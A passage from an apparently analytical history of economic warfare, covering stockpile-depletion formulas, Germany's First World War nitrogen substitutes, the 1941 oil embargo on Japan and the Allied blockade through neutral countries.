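$$T=\frac{S}{e-r}$$

$T$ is the number of months before essential uses run short, and $S$ is the target's stock, measured in months of normal use. $e$ is the share of normal supply that essential uses need after substitution, and $r$ is the share that still arrives. With a stock of one month, essential needs of 50% and a remaining supply of 40%, essential uses run short after ten months. If only 10% still arrives, they run short after two and a half. If $r$ is at least as large as $e$, they never run short. The formula assumes that the target saves its stock for essential uses, so a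 badly organised target will run short sooner.

In November 1943 Hitler wanted to hold the Ukrainian manganese mines at Nikopol at all costs, because he thought arms production would stop within three months without them. Speer's steel experts found that Germany had enough manganese in stock for eleven or twelve months, or eighteen if steelmakers substituted other metals. The chromium stockpile would last only 5.6 months if Turkey stopped its deliveries, and Speer expected production of most major weapons to end one to three months after that. Both metals went into high-grade steel, but chromium was a far better candidate for a bottleneck because it would run out much sooner.

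**Unimportant uses.** The London economists obtained British figures on how many bearings went to each military and civilian use. To estimate $e$, they would also have needed engineers' estimates of how many of those bearings designers could remove, and how quickly. A planner should seek these estimates for military equipment as well as civilian goods.

The 1943 plan did not target 24% of German bearing production. Together with direct imports from Sweden, that would have left Germany with roughly a third of its normal supply even if every raid had succeeded. If that was enough for essential uses, the campaign could not have worked.

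**Time to rebuild.** The attack has to keep supply down for longer than $T$, and aerial photographs are a poor guide to whether it will. German air staff officers once concluded from photographs that they had stopped production at a Soviet synthetic rubber plant for many months. Speer showed the pictures to the manager of a German rubber plant, who pointed out important sections the bombs had missed and expected full production within a week or two.

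If the enemy can rebuild a target, planners have to allow for repeat attacks. Returning to Schweinfurt meant risking heavy losses, but some targets are easier to hit while under repair. In May 1943 British bombers breached the Möhne dam, which supplied water to the Ruhr's industry. Germany brought in thousands of workers and closed the gap in September, just before the autumn rains. Speer thought a few incendiary bombs could have set fire to the wooden scaffolding, but the British did not attack the dam during the repairs.

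## Checking what the target can make for itself: Germany, 1914–1918

In the First World War, Germany fought on for almost four years after losing its direct supply of saltpetre, because its chemists already knew how to make nitrates from air and coal. Germany had imported all its saltpetre from Chile, and needed it for both explosives and fertiliser. Saltpetre therefore looked like a far easier target than ball bearings in the Second World War, most of which came from German factories that the Allies had to bomb. In 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had warned in a newspaper that a power able to close Chile's few nitrate ports could leave its enemy almost unable to fight. The Royal Navy ended Germany's direct supply in December 1914, when it destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands.

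### Shells and fields

Saltpetre is sodium nitrate, a compound of nitrogen. Manufacturers treated it with sulphuric acid to get nitric acid, which turns toluene, a liquid from coal tar, into TNT, and cellulose into propellant for guns. Farmers spread saltpetre on their fields, since most crops cannot take nitrogen from the air. German newspaper figures quoted by Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, show where the country's nitrogen came from in 1913:

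| Source | Tons of nitrogen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean saltpetre | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonia from gasworks | 92,000 | 41% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 4,500 | 2% |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | 4,000 | 2% |

Germany therefore stood to lose just over half its nitrogen, but most of its saltpetre went to farms. Worldwide, the explosives industry used a fifth of Chile's exports before the war, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. A government at war would cut fertiliser first and keep the saltpetre for explosives. It could also use the ammonia for explosives if chemists could turn it into nitric acid on a large scale.

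### The raw materials office

Four days after Britain declared war, Walther Rathenau, an industrialist from the electrical company AEG, told the Prussian War Ministry that Germany had enough essential materials for only a limited number of months. Within days the war minister had put him in charge of a new War Raw Materials Department. In *The organization of raw materials supply*, Rathenau (1915) recalled that officials wanted six months to compile statistics on the country's stocks. He instead questioned the ministry's 900 to 1,000 suppliers and assumed that the rest of industry held similar stocks relative to its needs. Within two weeks he had a usable estimate, which showed that most materials would run out in well under a year.

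The department then requisitioned whatever was scarce. Owners could still process and sell their goods, but only for war purposes. Each industry ran non-profit companies, subject to a government veto, that shared out the materials at fixed prices. Rathenau's colleagues at AEG warned him that the decrees could put 60,000 AEG workers out of a job. The decrees forced the shift from marginal to essential uses that Olson described, by order instead of through prices. The department also bought goods in neutral countries, seized stocks in Belgium and northern France, and arranged new production. It was not responsible for food or liquid fuel, which turned out to be two of the hardest things to replace.

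### From captured saltpetre to nitrates from the air

The German army captured more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, but by November 1914 explosives makers needed about 20,000 tons a month. Rathenau explained the problem with invented figures that kept the true proportions. A stock of 140 units would last fourteen months if the army used 10 a month, but the army's demand rose to 16, 21 and then 27, at which rate the stock would last only five months. He had ordered new nitrate works before these demands arrived, only because he suspected the war might grow. He thought that if he had waited two or three months, the army would have run short during its 1915 offensive in Galicia.

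He also said that the new factories had been built by about Christmas 1914, which is too optimistic. Travis's book *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (2015) shows that much of the expansion was still being planned in 1915, and that both sides were short of explosives for shells that March. Germany used chlorine gas at Ypres in April partly because of this shortage.

To replace saltpetre, Germany had to produce ammonia and turn it into nitric acid. Two of its three main sources of ammonia were coal processing and cyanamide production. Coke ovens and gasworks gave off ammonia as a by-product, so output depended on how much coal they processed. Cyanamide works heated lime and coal in electric furnaces to make calcium carbide, passed nitrogen over the hot carbide, and treated the resulting calcium cyanamide with steam to release ammonia. The equipment was fairly simple but used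 a great deal of electricity.

The Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

Four volumes of nitrogen and hydrogen become two of ammonia, so high pressure increases the yield. The reaction gives off heat, so a low temperature also increases the yield, but it makes the reaction far too slow. The chemist Fritz Haber calculated that at 600°C and 200 atmospheres, about 8% of the gas would be ammonia at equilibrium. A catalyst makes the reaction reach equilibrium quickly. The plant then cools the gas, draws off the ammonia as a liquid and sends the remaining gas back through the reactor.

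Carl Bosch, an engineer and chemist at BASF, had to turn Haber's bench-top apparatus into a factory. Hot hydrogen under pressure made the steel vessels brittle until they burst. Bosch lined them with soft iron and drilled small holes in the outer wall to let the hydrogen escape. His colleagues ran more than two thousand tests to find a cheap iron catalyst. BASF opened its first ammonia factory at Oppau on the Rhine in September 1913, four years after Haber's July 1909 demonstration.

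To make nitric acid, chemists passed ammonia and air over a hot catalyst. This produced nitric oxide, which took up more oxygen and dissolved in water to form dilute acid. A plant at Gerthe in the Ruhr had done this since 1908, using ammonia from coke ovens. The usual catalyst was platinum, which came mainly from Russia, but in July 1914 BASF found one based on iron oxide. Explosives makers needed concentrated acid, and at first they could get it only by turning the dilute acid into sodium nitrate and treating that with sulphuric acid. From May 1915 BASF could concentrate the dilute acid directly.

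Records of BASF's ammonia output survive mostly as daily or monthly rates. Converted into yearly rates, they are roughly:

| Date | Oppau (tons of ammonia a year) | Leuna (tons of ammonia a year) |
|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | 7,000 | – |
| January 1916 | 29,000 | – |
| September 1916 | 60,000 | – |
| Early 1917 | 90,000 | – |
| 1918 | 90,000 | 146,000 |

BASF built Leuna in central Germany, out of reach of the French bombers that had first attacked Oppau in May 1915. It signed the contract in April 1916 and shipped the first trainload of ammonia a year later. The 1918 figure for Leuna is a British estimate and looks too high. According to Travis, the extension that was to raise capacity from 75,000 to 160,000 tons a year was not yet in service when the war ended.

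### Which substitutes worked

Germans called substitute goods *ersatz*, and by December 1915 Rathenau said that only a few industries still worked entirely with their pre-war materials. The results varied widely:

| Scarce good | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saltpetre | Ammonia from air and coal | Kept the guns supplied, but left farms short |
| Toluene for TNT | Ammonium nitrate, as 40% of the shell filling | Worked, but used more nitrogen |
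| Cotton for propellant | Wood cellulose | Worked |
| Nickel, tin and tungsten | Metal from new German mines | Output rose |
| Copper, brass and bronze | Zinc, steel and collected household objects | Eased the shortage |
| Wool and cotton cloth | Mixed fibres and yarn spun from paper | Stretched supplies, but paper cloth weakened when wet |
| Natural rubber | Synthetic rubber | Adequate for hard goods such as battery cases, poor for tyres |
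| Oil | Benzene from coke ovens | Fuel stayed critically short |
| Potatoes | Turnips | Poor food, remembered for the "turnip winter" of 1916–17 |

Most of the successful substitutes used something Germany had in quantity, such as air, wood or zinc, and were good enough for the job. Nitrogen from the air worked as well in shells as nitrogen from Chile, but the substitute rubber was stiff and made bad tyres. Benzene was a usable fuel, but Germany's coke ovens could supply only limited amounts.

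Food was hard to replace because most substitutes were other foods, which were also scarce. Fats were especially difficult. Germany had imported 97% of its vegetable oils and fats before the war, according to 1914-1918-online, and had switched almost all its oilseed land to sugar beet.

The government made the food shortage worse in trying to save grain. On the advice of an expert commission, Germany slaughtered nine million pigs by mid-April 1915 because they ate food that people could eat. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany During World War 1*, call this one of the low points of the official response. Pigs also supplied manure, which farmers needed more because explosives factories were taking their fertiliser. The government also capped the prices of some foods, and farmers switched to producing others.

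### What the new nitrogen cost

In late 1914 the Oppau plant stopped making fertiliser and began supplying ammonia for munitions. In August 1916 the army's new commanders, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, launched a programme to double or even triple weapons production. In September Hindenburg's office demanded that farms give up still more nitrogen. Officials meeting in Berlin that day expected agriculture to get only three fifths of the nitrogen it needed. Germany had its own potash and got phosphate from steelmaking, but neither can replace nitrogen as a crop nutrient.

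Domestic output of rye and wheat fell from 985,000 tons a month in 1916 to 703,000 in 1917. Lack of nitrogen was only part of the reason, since the army had also taken two thirds of male farmworkers and many of the horses. Historians disagree about how much of the resulting hunger the blockade caused, but making shells clearly left Germany with less bread. In January 1918, after severe food shortages and unrest, officials planned to send some Haber-Bosch ammonia back to the farms.

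The nitrogen works also competed with the rest of the war economy for coal, labour and steel. Oppau needed coke to make its hydrogen, and the big new cyanamide works ran on electricity from brown coal. One smaller nitric acid plant closed in early 1917 for lack of coal, and power shortages cut capacity at the cyanamide works. Expanding the cyanamide works at Knapsack, near Cologne, raised its workforce from 60 to 400. The larger ammonia converters at Oppau were steel vessels twelve metres high, and Krupp, the country's leading arms maker, was among the firms that made such equipment. The government also had to release chemists from the army.

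### Did Haber-Bosch save Germany?

After the war, several chemists said that Germany would have collapsed early without Haber's invention. Herbert Levinstein, a British chemist, thought the collapse would have come just after the Battle of the Marne in September 1914. The German chemist Otto Hahn remembered the physicist Max Planck saying in 1935 that it would have come within three months of the war's start. Others put it in 1915. Travis rejects these early dates. Oppau was still making fertiliser in the first months of the war, and BASF did not begin its own large-scale production of nitric acid until May 1915. Germany got through those months mainly on stored and captured saltpetre.

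Even in September 1916, the Haber-Bosch process supplied only 5,000 of the 17,700 tons of ammonia that Germany made each month. Coke ovens supplied 8,000 tons and cyanamide works 4,700. Most of the coke-oven ammonia went to farms, so without the Haber-Bosch plant at Oppau, the government could have sent more of it to the explosives factories and accepted a worse harvest. It could perhaps also have built more cyanamide works, if it had found the electricity to run them. The lack of Haber-Bosch alone would probably not have forced Germany to stop fighting within a year.

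The Haber-Bosch process mattered more later. Officials expected no further increase in output from the coke ovens, and the 1916 programme relied heavily on the Leuna plant. The British chemist Harold Hartley, who inspected German factories in 1919, thought that Germany probably could not have continued the war after 1916 without the process. That is more plausible, though it assumes that Germany would have built little else instead.

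There is a better case for the less famous invention, the conversion of ammonia into nitric acid. All three sources of ammonia depended on it to supply the explosives industry. Without it, Germany would have had only its stocks, a little acid from electric-arc furnaces that made nitric oxide directly from air, and whatever nitrates it could buy from Norway. It would probably have run seriously short of shells in 1915.

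### What to check before cutting off an input

British planners had good reason to suspect that Germany could replace saltpetre. Haber had described the nitrogen industry to chemists in Liverpool in November 1913. A year earlier, the engineer Ernest Kilburn Scott had warned the Royal Society of Arts that most Continental countries had plants for fixing nitrogen from the air while Britain had none.

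But a country may know that a process exists and still be unable to run it. Allied chemists tried to reproduce Haber-Bosch during the war and failed. The planner should find out whether the target has a working plant and engineers who have solved the practical problems of running it. If the target has only a laboratory result, it may be years from production, as BASF was in 1909.

A target with a working process can expand much faster. Oppau quadrupled its output in little more than a year. The government commissioned two large cyanamide works in March 1915, and both were producing by the end of the year. Leuna took about a year from contract to first delivery. So a planner facing a capable industrial state might allow nine to twelve months for a large new plant, and longer for it to reach full output.

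The target's stocks have to last until then, and the formula from the ball-bearing case can show whether they will. With no new supply, Rathenau's 140 units would have lasted five months at a demand of 27 a month. If existing plants had supplied 13 of the 27, the stock would have lasted ten months, about long enough to build a new plant. The forecast has to use wartime demand, which in Germany soon proved far higher than first estimated.

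The planner also needs a list of what the substitute consumes, with quantities. Saltpetre arrived from Chile ready to use. To replace it, Germany needed coal, power stations, special steel, skilled workers and railways to move the ammonia, all of which were in short supply by 1917. Two large Haber-Bosch works also replaced much of the Chilean supply, and bombers could eventually reach both.

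## Expecting a counter-attack: the oil embargo on Japan in 1941

Germany needed about a year to build each of its big nitrate works. A government with a strong army and navy may decide that seizing a new supply is quicker than building a substitute. Mild measures give the target little reason to yield, but crippling ones give it a reason to attack before its strength runs down. The League of Nations chose mild measures against Italy in 1935. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, and Japan attacked about four months later.

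### Leaving out oil: Italy, 1935–36

After Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, League members stopped selling it arms, refused it credit and stopped buying its exports. According to *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024), the boycott would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. An oil embargo might have worked sooner, but British leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy and feared that cutting off its oil would provoke an attack. France also wanted to keep Italy as an informal ally against Germany.

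Besides fearing war, the League had a practical reason to leave oil out of its sanctions on Italy. The United States, which was not a member, produced two thirds of the world's oil, and its neutrality laws did not allow President Franklin Roosevelt to impose an oil embargo. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia, 2000) found that Italy was vulnerable to an oil embargo, but an earlier version concluded that an embargo by the League alone would have failed.

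*Sanctions and Security* (Baer, 1973) explains that League members had thought limited sanctions stood a fair chance of working if they had enough time. Ethiopia collapsed before they did, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936. By being cautious, the League avoided a war with Italy that year, but it failed to save Ethiopia and still drove Italy towards Germany.

### How a ration became an embargo

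Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, and it depended on imported oil. In 1940 the United States supplied 76.7% of Japan's petroleum imports and the Dutch East Indies 14.6%, according to *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024). Roosevelt considered an oil embargo in December 1937, after Japanese forces sank an American gunboat, but decided that it might provoke an armed response.

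The United States gradually tightened its restrictions on exports to Japan. It discouraged sales of aircraft parts in 1938, then restricted aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal in July 1940 and all iron and steel scrap that autumn. Okazaki and Okubo cite the historian Akio Watanabe, who thinks these half-measures strengthened the hardliners in Tokyo. The hardliners believed that Japan could bear sanctions for a while and then become self-sufficient by taking the Western colonies in Southeast Asia.

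Japan first tried to get more oil from the Dutch East Indies by negotiation, but the talks broke down in June 1941. On 2 July its leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could threaten the Dutch. According to Donovan's *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War*, they thought the United States was less than 50% likely to respond with sanctions.

On 24 July Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, why he had let Japan buy oil for two years. According to Welles (1941), *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)*, he said a cut-off would have given Japan a reason to seize the Dutch East Indies. He added that if Japan tried that, the Dutch would resist and Britain would join them, creating "an exceedingly serious situation" for the United States. He offered to seek an agreement making Indochina neutral if Japan withdrew. The next day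 he froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch soon did the same.

Japan now needed an export licence to buy American oil and a Treasury licence to pay for it. *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, dated 31 July, proposed banning fuel suitable for aircraft and limiting other oil products to the amounts Japan had bought in 1935–36, and Roosevelt approved. Welles cancelled the existing licences on 1 August (*The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*, 1941), but the State Department had issued some new ones by 11 August. Newspapers also reported a limit rather than a total ban.

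The oil stopped because Japan could not get permission to pay for it. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) was still considering whether to release frozen money while Japan had other funds it could use. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated the committee that decided on payments. He wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" and claimed it would not provoke war, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. The committee never released the money. Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026), drawing on the historian Jonathan Utley, says Secretary of State Cordell Hull did not learn how far Acheson had gone until September, by which time relaxing the freeze would have sent the wrong signal.

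### How long the oil would last

Outsiders disagreed about the size of Japan's reserve. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported estimates from 6.0 million to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure was closer to the truth (Warships Research, *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941*, 2024). One of his sources put yearly consumption at about 5.9 million tons. Donovan puts the reserve at 50 million barrels in September and says the navy alone was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, or about 2.1 million a month.

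| Estimate | Stock | Consumption | Time until empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaché's low figure | 6.0 million tons | 5.9 million tons a year | 12 months |
| Attaché's high figure | 10.8 million tons | 5.9 million tons a year | 22 months |
| Donovan, navy only | 50 million barrels | 2.1 million barrels a month | 24 months |

The navy-only calculation is too generous, because the army and civilians also needed oil. Fifty million barrels is nearly seven million tons, or about 14 months of normal use for the whole country. Japan could still obtain roughly a tenth of its usual supply. With the formula from the ball-bearing case, the stock would last

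$$T=\frac{S}{e-r}=\frac{14}{1-0.1}\approx 16\text{ months}$$

if Japan saved nothing, and 23 months if it cut consumption to 70% of normal. Japanese leaders expected the stock to run out within two years, which was therefore realistic only if they economised heavily. In September the war minister was already telling students to save fuel, according to the Japanese archive JACAR.

But Japan could not wait two years and then go to war, because it needed oil to fight with. If $R$ is the reserve, $W$ the amount needed to fight until captured oilfields can supply the fleet, and $c$ the monthly consumption while waiting, the target has to attack within

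$$t=\frac{R-W}{c}$$

months. Suppose Japan needed to keep 40 million of its 50 million barrels for the war. Even if only the navy's consumption counted, it could wait less than five months. The 40 million is an illustration, not a Japanese estimate, but it shows how a two-year reserve can leave only a few months for diplomacy.

A British government study in 1937 correctly predicted that an embargo would take one or two years to leave Japan short of oil, but Japan's leaders had to decide much earlier how to respond.

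### From a shrinking reserve to war

On 6 September Japan's leaders met before Emperor Hirohito and agreed to be ready for war by the end of October while continuing to negotiate. According to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), when the emperor questioned Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano admitted that Japan could not defeat the United States militarily. A paper circulated at the meeting argued that conceding one point would only bring more American demands, until Japan lay "prostrate at the feet of the United States".

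In mid-October, Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda still thought an agreement was possible. But later that month, participants at another conference heard that if Japan did not hold the southern oilfields by March, it would run out of oil in about 18 months. On 5 November, Japan's leaders set 1 December as the deadline for diplomacy.

Japan had reasons besides oil to hurry. Donovan says the Allies were adding 4,000 soldiers a month in Malaya and the Philippines. Japanese planners also feared a Soviet attack in the spring, and the monsoon would make landings harder after December. Storms limited the days on which ships could refuel on the way to Hawaii.

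The oil Japan wanted was in a Dutch colony. Japan had obtained British cabinet minutes showing that Britain would fight alongside the Dutch if the colony was attacked, and it expected the United States to support Britain. American bombers and ships in the Philippines could also attack tankers carrying the oil home. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, feared that the American Pacific Fleet would strike while his ships were busy in the south. He proposed to cripple it first by attacking its base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and threatened to resign when the naval staff objected. Japan carried out the attack on 7 December.

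In the summer of 1941, a government institute staffed by promising young officers simulated a war with the United States over Southeast Asian oil and concluded that Japan could not win. *Desperate Measures* (2020) reports that the institute briefed the cabinet and that Hideki Tojo, then war minister and soon prime minister, paid close attention. The article calls Japan's decision to go to war a "Hail Mary" strategy, which leaders try despite a very low chance of success because they think they have little to lose.

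Donovan describes Japan's choice as one between certain decline and a war it might conceivably win. Japan could also have accepted the American terms and left China and Indochina, but its leaders counted that as a defeat too, so they chose war. Before assuming that a target will avoid a war it expects to lose, a planner needs to know what its leaders think they would lose by giving in.

### Did the embargo cause the war?

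Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japanese aggression led to sanctions, which led to more aggression. They treat the oil reserve as central to the decision for war. By their own account, though, much of Japan's policy of conquest came before the embargo. Kanji Ishihara, an army officer, studied in Germany in 1923 and 1924 to find out why it had lost the First World War. He concluded that Japan had to be able to withstand a blockade and should use the Asian mainland's resources to do so. In 1931 he helped organise the seizure of Manchuria.

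In *Did Japan Ever Suffer from a Shortage of Natural Resources*, Yasuba doubts that Japan had a severe resource shortage before its military expansion in the 1930s, and argues that the expansion created one. Japan had already decided to move into southern Indochina, with Dutch oil in mind, before Roosevelt froze its assets.

The embargo explains much of the timing of Japan's attack, but not why Japan wanted an empire. If some American oil had still been arriving, Japan could have put off the decision into 1942. By then, Allied defences would have been stronger and Japan would have known that Germany had failed to take Moscow. It might still have attacked, or it might have kept fighting in China with American fuel. The evidence best supports the view that the embargo brought forward a war that Japan's aims had already made likely. The evidence that war was unavoidable is weaker, since Japan's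 leaders argued over the decision for months.

Historians also dispute whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil completely. Donovan and Utley think he did not. The plan he approved on 31 July is good evidence for their view, as is his explanation to Nomura a week earlier. But Friar Musings says there are good indications that Roosevelt knew what Acheson was doing and let it continue, and Okazaki and Okubo note that he later refused to resume supplies unless Japan withdrew from China. Roosevelt probably intended a ration in July and had accepted a total embargo by the autumn.

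American officials had considered the danger of a counter-attack. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained that the State Department had allowed oil sales to gain time for rearmament. The department had feared a Japanese attack on British or Dutch colonies more than one on the United States. By the end of July 1941, Bacon thought a prompt move against the Dutch had become less likely, because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left Japan open to attack from all sides if it started a war in the Pacific. Her argument was reasonable, but it considered the risks of attacking and gave too little weight to what Japan expected to happen if it waited.

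### Germany's fear of another blockade

German leaders drew much the same lesson from 1918 as Ishihara did. Hunger and strikes had preceded Germany's collapse, and many Germans blamed the Allied blockade. Hitler's drive for self-sufficiency still left the country short of food. Harrison and Voth write that the Nazis planned to conquer the farmland to the east and take its food for Germans, knowing that the people who lived there would starve.

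W. N. Medlicott, the official historian of the British blockade, thought this fear had helped to draw Germany into its disastrous war with the Soviet Union. In that sense, he wrote, "the fear of blockade may have been more important than the blockade itself" in bringing about Germany's defeat. He was right to be cautious, because Hitler also wanted the East for German settlement and would have had reasons to invade even without the threat of blockade.

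The conquest also failed as a way of getting supplies. Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that occupied and dependent Europe contributed 93.6 billion Reichsmarks to the German war economy, of which the occupied East provided only a tenth. Germany got far more from western Europe, especially France, although the East supplied many forced labourers. Japan did capture the oilfields it wanted, but American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying the oil home.

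Fear of a blockade may push a government into a war it will lose. This helps the side threatening the blockade to defeat that government, but the countries it invades suffer terribly, and the threat has failed if it was meant to keep the peace.

### When denial provokes an attack

A target is most likely to attack when it expects to be too weak to fight after a certain date, still has forces that could seize what it needs, and finds the terms for ending the pressure unacceptable. Japan met all three conditions in the autumn of 1941. The small states that gave in quickly to sanctions between the wars had no comparable forces, so the prospect of growing weaker gave them no reason to attack.

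A ration can remove the deadline that a full embargo imposes on its target. If the United States had allowed Japan enough oil to bring its total supply to half of normal, and Japan had cut consumption to 70% of normal, its 14-month reserve would have lasted almost six years. However, Japan could have used the oil against China. The denying side also has to make sure its own officials deliver the ration, because Japan's leaders could not base their plans on export licences that never produced any oil.

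Broadberry and Harrison argue that the United States might have deterred Japan had it been readier for war. It had moved its Pacific Fleet to Hawaii as a warning, but this put the fleet within Japan's reach. The reinforcements it sent to the Philippines were too few to stop an attack in 1941, but there were enough of them to make Japan worry about 1942. A planner should therefore try to have the defences in place before cutting off the supply, because until they are ready, attacking looks better to the target than waiting.

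In July, Roosevelt offered terms that required Japan to leave Indochina, but later American terms also required it to leave China, where it had been fighting for four years. Nomura had warned him that even withdrawing from Indochina would be hard because of the loss of face. Japan's leaders also doubted that one concession would end the pressure. To make yielding a real alternative to war, the United States would have had to state exactly what would restart the oil, ask for something Japan could accept, and convince its leaders that further demands would not follow. By late 1941, such an offer might have meant leaving Japan in control of much of China.

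## Closing the routes through neutral countries, 1914–1918

The United States and the Dutch could cut off most of Japan's oil by refusing to sell it. Britain had a harder task in 1914. Its navy could keep German ships off the oceans, but American firms still wanted to sell to Germany, and merchants in the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland were well placed to pass the goods on. Britain and France spent more than two years finding ways to stop this trade.

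### How the trade moved

Mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous for warships to wait outside German ports, so the Royal Navy set up a "distant blockade", patrolling the English Channel and the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. It worked at once against German ships. The historian Alan Kramer, in 1914-1918-online, counts 1,500 ships in the German merchant fleet. Within a week of the outbreak of war, the Allies had captured 245 of them, 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic.

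German planners had expected worse. According to *Trade in War*, they had assumed that Britain would ignore the rights of neutral countries and cut Germany off completely, and they were surprised to find that they could still trade through their neighbours. Sending goods to the target through a third country in this way is called transshipment. American export figures show how quickly it grew:

| American exports | Before the war | After the outbreak |
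|---|---|---|
| New York to Germany, about a year | $90.7 million | $5.8 million |
| New York to Denmark, Norway and Sweden, about a year | $20 million | $104 million |
| Lard to Germany, August–December 1913 and 1914 | 68.7 million lb | 0.02 million lb |
| Lard to Scandinavia, August–December 1913 and 1914 | 2.1 million lb | 59.7 million lb |

New York's exports to Germany fell by $85 million, while its exports to the three Scandinavian countries rose by $84 million. In November 1914 British warships seized the *Kim* and three other ships on their way from New York to Copenhagen (*British Prize Court Decision in the Chicago Packing House Cases*, 1917). The case went to a British prize court, which decided what happened to captured ships and cargoes. Based on the evidence it heard, the court found that the four ships carried more than thirteen times as much lard as Denmark normally imported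 in a year (judgment quoted in Papers Past's *Facts from the Prize Court*).

The paperwork was often implausible. In 1916 the British ambassador in Washington complained of meat addressed to dock labourers, a baker and a maker of musical instruments (Spring Rice, *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State*). At one point cotton filled the quays and warehouses of Gothenburg, yet Swedish spinners could not get any. French officials noticed that Italy, which grew plenty of olives, had begun importing olive oil from Spain. Italian merchants were reselling it to Germany through Switzerland (Cundy, 2015, *A "Weapon of Starvation"*).

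### Searching ships and tracing cargoes

The Allies first tried to stop this trade by seizing contraband, meaning goods that a country at war may take from neutral ships. The Declaration of London, a naval code that governments had negotiated in 1909 but never ratified, divided goods into three groups. A navy could seize "absolute" contraband, such as guns, if it was bound for the enemy, even through a neutral port. It could seize "conditional" contraband, such as food and fuel, only if it was bound for the enemy's government or forces and was not travelling through a neutral port. It could never seize goods on the free list.

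Under these rules, Germany could have imported American grain through Rotterdam without limit. On 20 August 1914 Britain therefore claimed the right to seize conditional contraband even when it was bound for a neutral port. *Neutrality in the balance* (Kruizinga, 2005) shows that ministers justified this partly with false reports that the German government had taken control of all the country's food. Britain then kept lengthening the contraband lists, and by late December absolute contraband included a wide range of metals, ores and alloys.

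The navy could rarely search a large steamer at sea, because smugglers hid metal in cargo such as bales of hay and a search meant moving much of the load. Warships sent suspect vessels to Kirkwall in Orkney and other ports, where unloading and reloading a ship could take three or four weeks. Even a full search could not show who would eventually consume goods such as lard. Cobb (2017), in *Evasion or Enforcement*, argues that the blockade was enforced mainly from government offices in London. Officials there compared cargo lists with reports on merchants, banks and insurers from consuls and other informants. Their inquiry into one Philadelphia metals firm, E. J. Lavino, took a year and covered three continents.

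In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around Britain a war zone in which its submarines would sink ships without warning. Britain and France responded on 11 March with an order to stop all goods going to or coming from Germany, whether or not they were contraband. Officials still had to work out which cargoes bound for Copenhagen or Rotterdam were really going to Germany. By the middle of the year the British government knew the policy was not working properly.

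### Making neutral merchants responsible

Dutch merchants knew their customers far better than British officials did. Britain wanted the Dutch government to guarantee that imports would stay in the country, but a treaty kept the Rhine open to trade, and such a guarantee might have provoked a German invasion. Germany had not invaded the Netherlands partly because it wanted a neutral outlet to the sea. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had called the country Germany's "windpipe".

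In November 1914 Dutch shipowners and merchants founded the Netherlands Overseas Trust, a private company that could make promises the government could not. The Trust received goods from abroad on behalf of importers. Each importer signed a contract not to sell the goods on to Germany or its allies and deposited securities or a bank guarantee as collateral. According to 1914-1918-online's *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014), the Allies let the Trust's cargoes through after a short stop in a British port. A minister told Parliament in July 1915 that British exporters also needed the Trust's written consent to get a licence for restricted goods (Hansard (1915)). Merchants in Switzerland and Scandinavia later made similar agreements.

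Many of the Trust's founders traded with the Dutch East Indies. In return for their help, they persuaded Britain to exempt goods such as coffee and tobacco, which they then sold in Germany at a large profit. These exemptions also made the Trust easier for Germany to tolerate. Kruizinga found that Dutch exports to Germany did not fall at first, and that German officials were slow to see the danger.

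Britain also put pressure on firms and shipping lines directly. An act of December 1915 let the government forbid British subjects to deal with named firms in neutral countries. A firm on this blacklist could lose its British bank, insurer and shipping line without anyone having to prove in court what a particular shipment contained. The blacklist angered Americans, and the US State Department's *Part II*, a collection of papers on neutral rights, includes protests and proposals for retaliation.

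Britain could use coal to put pressure on neutral shipping lines. Their steamers often refuelled with British coal, and Cobb lists the withholding of Welsh coal among the penalties for lines that would not cooperate. This penalty threatened a line's whole business, so it could matter more than the loss of one cargo.

For honest traders, the worst part of the system was the delay. From 1916 an American exporter could ask the British embassy in Washington to approve a cargo before loading. If officials in London were satisfied with the goods and the buyer, they issued a certificate called a navicert, and the cargo was likely to pass quickly. Applying was voluntary, but a cargo without a navicert was more likely to be held up. The certificates moved much of the checking from Kirkwall to the port of departure, where refusing a cargo cost everyone less.

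### Setting a quota

All these methods still depended on finding out where particular goods were going. At an Allied conference in Paris in June 1915, the French proposed limiting each neutral country to its pre-war imports. Officials would then only have to count what arrived:

$$\text{presumed excess}=M-(1+a)Q$$

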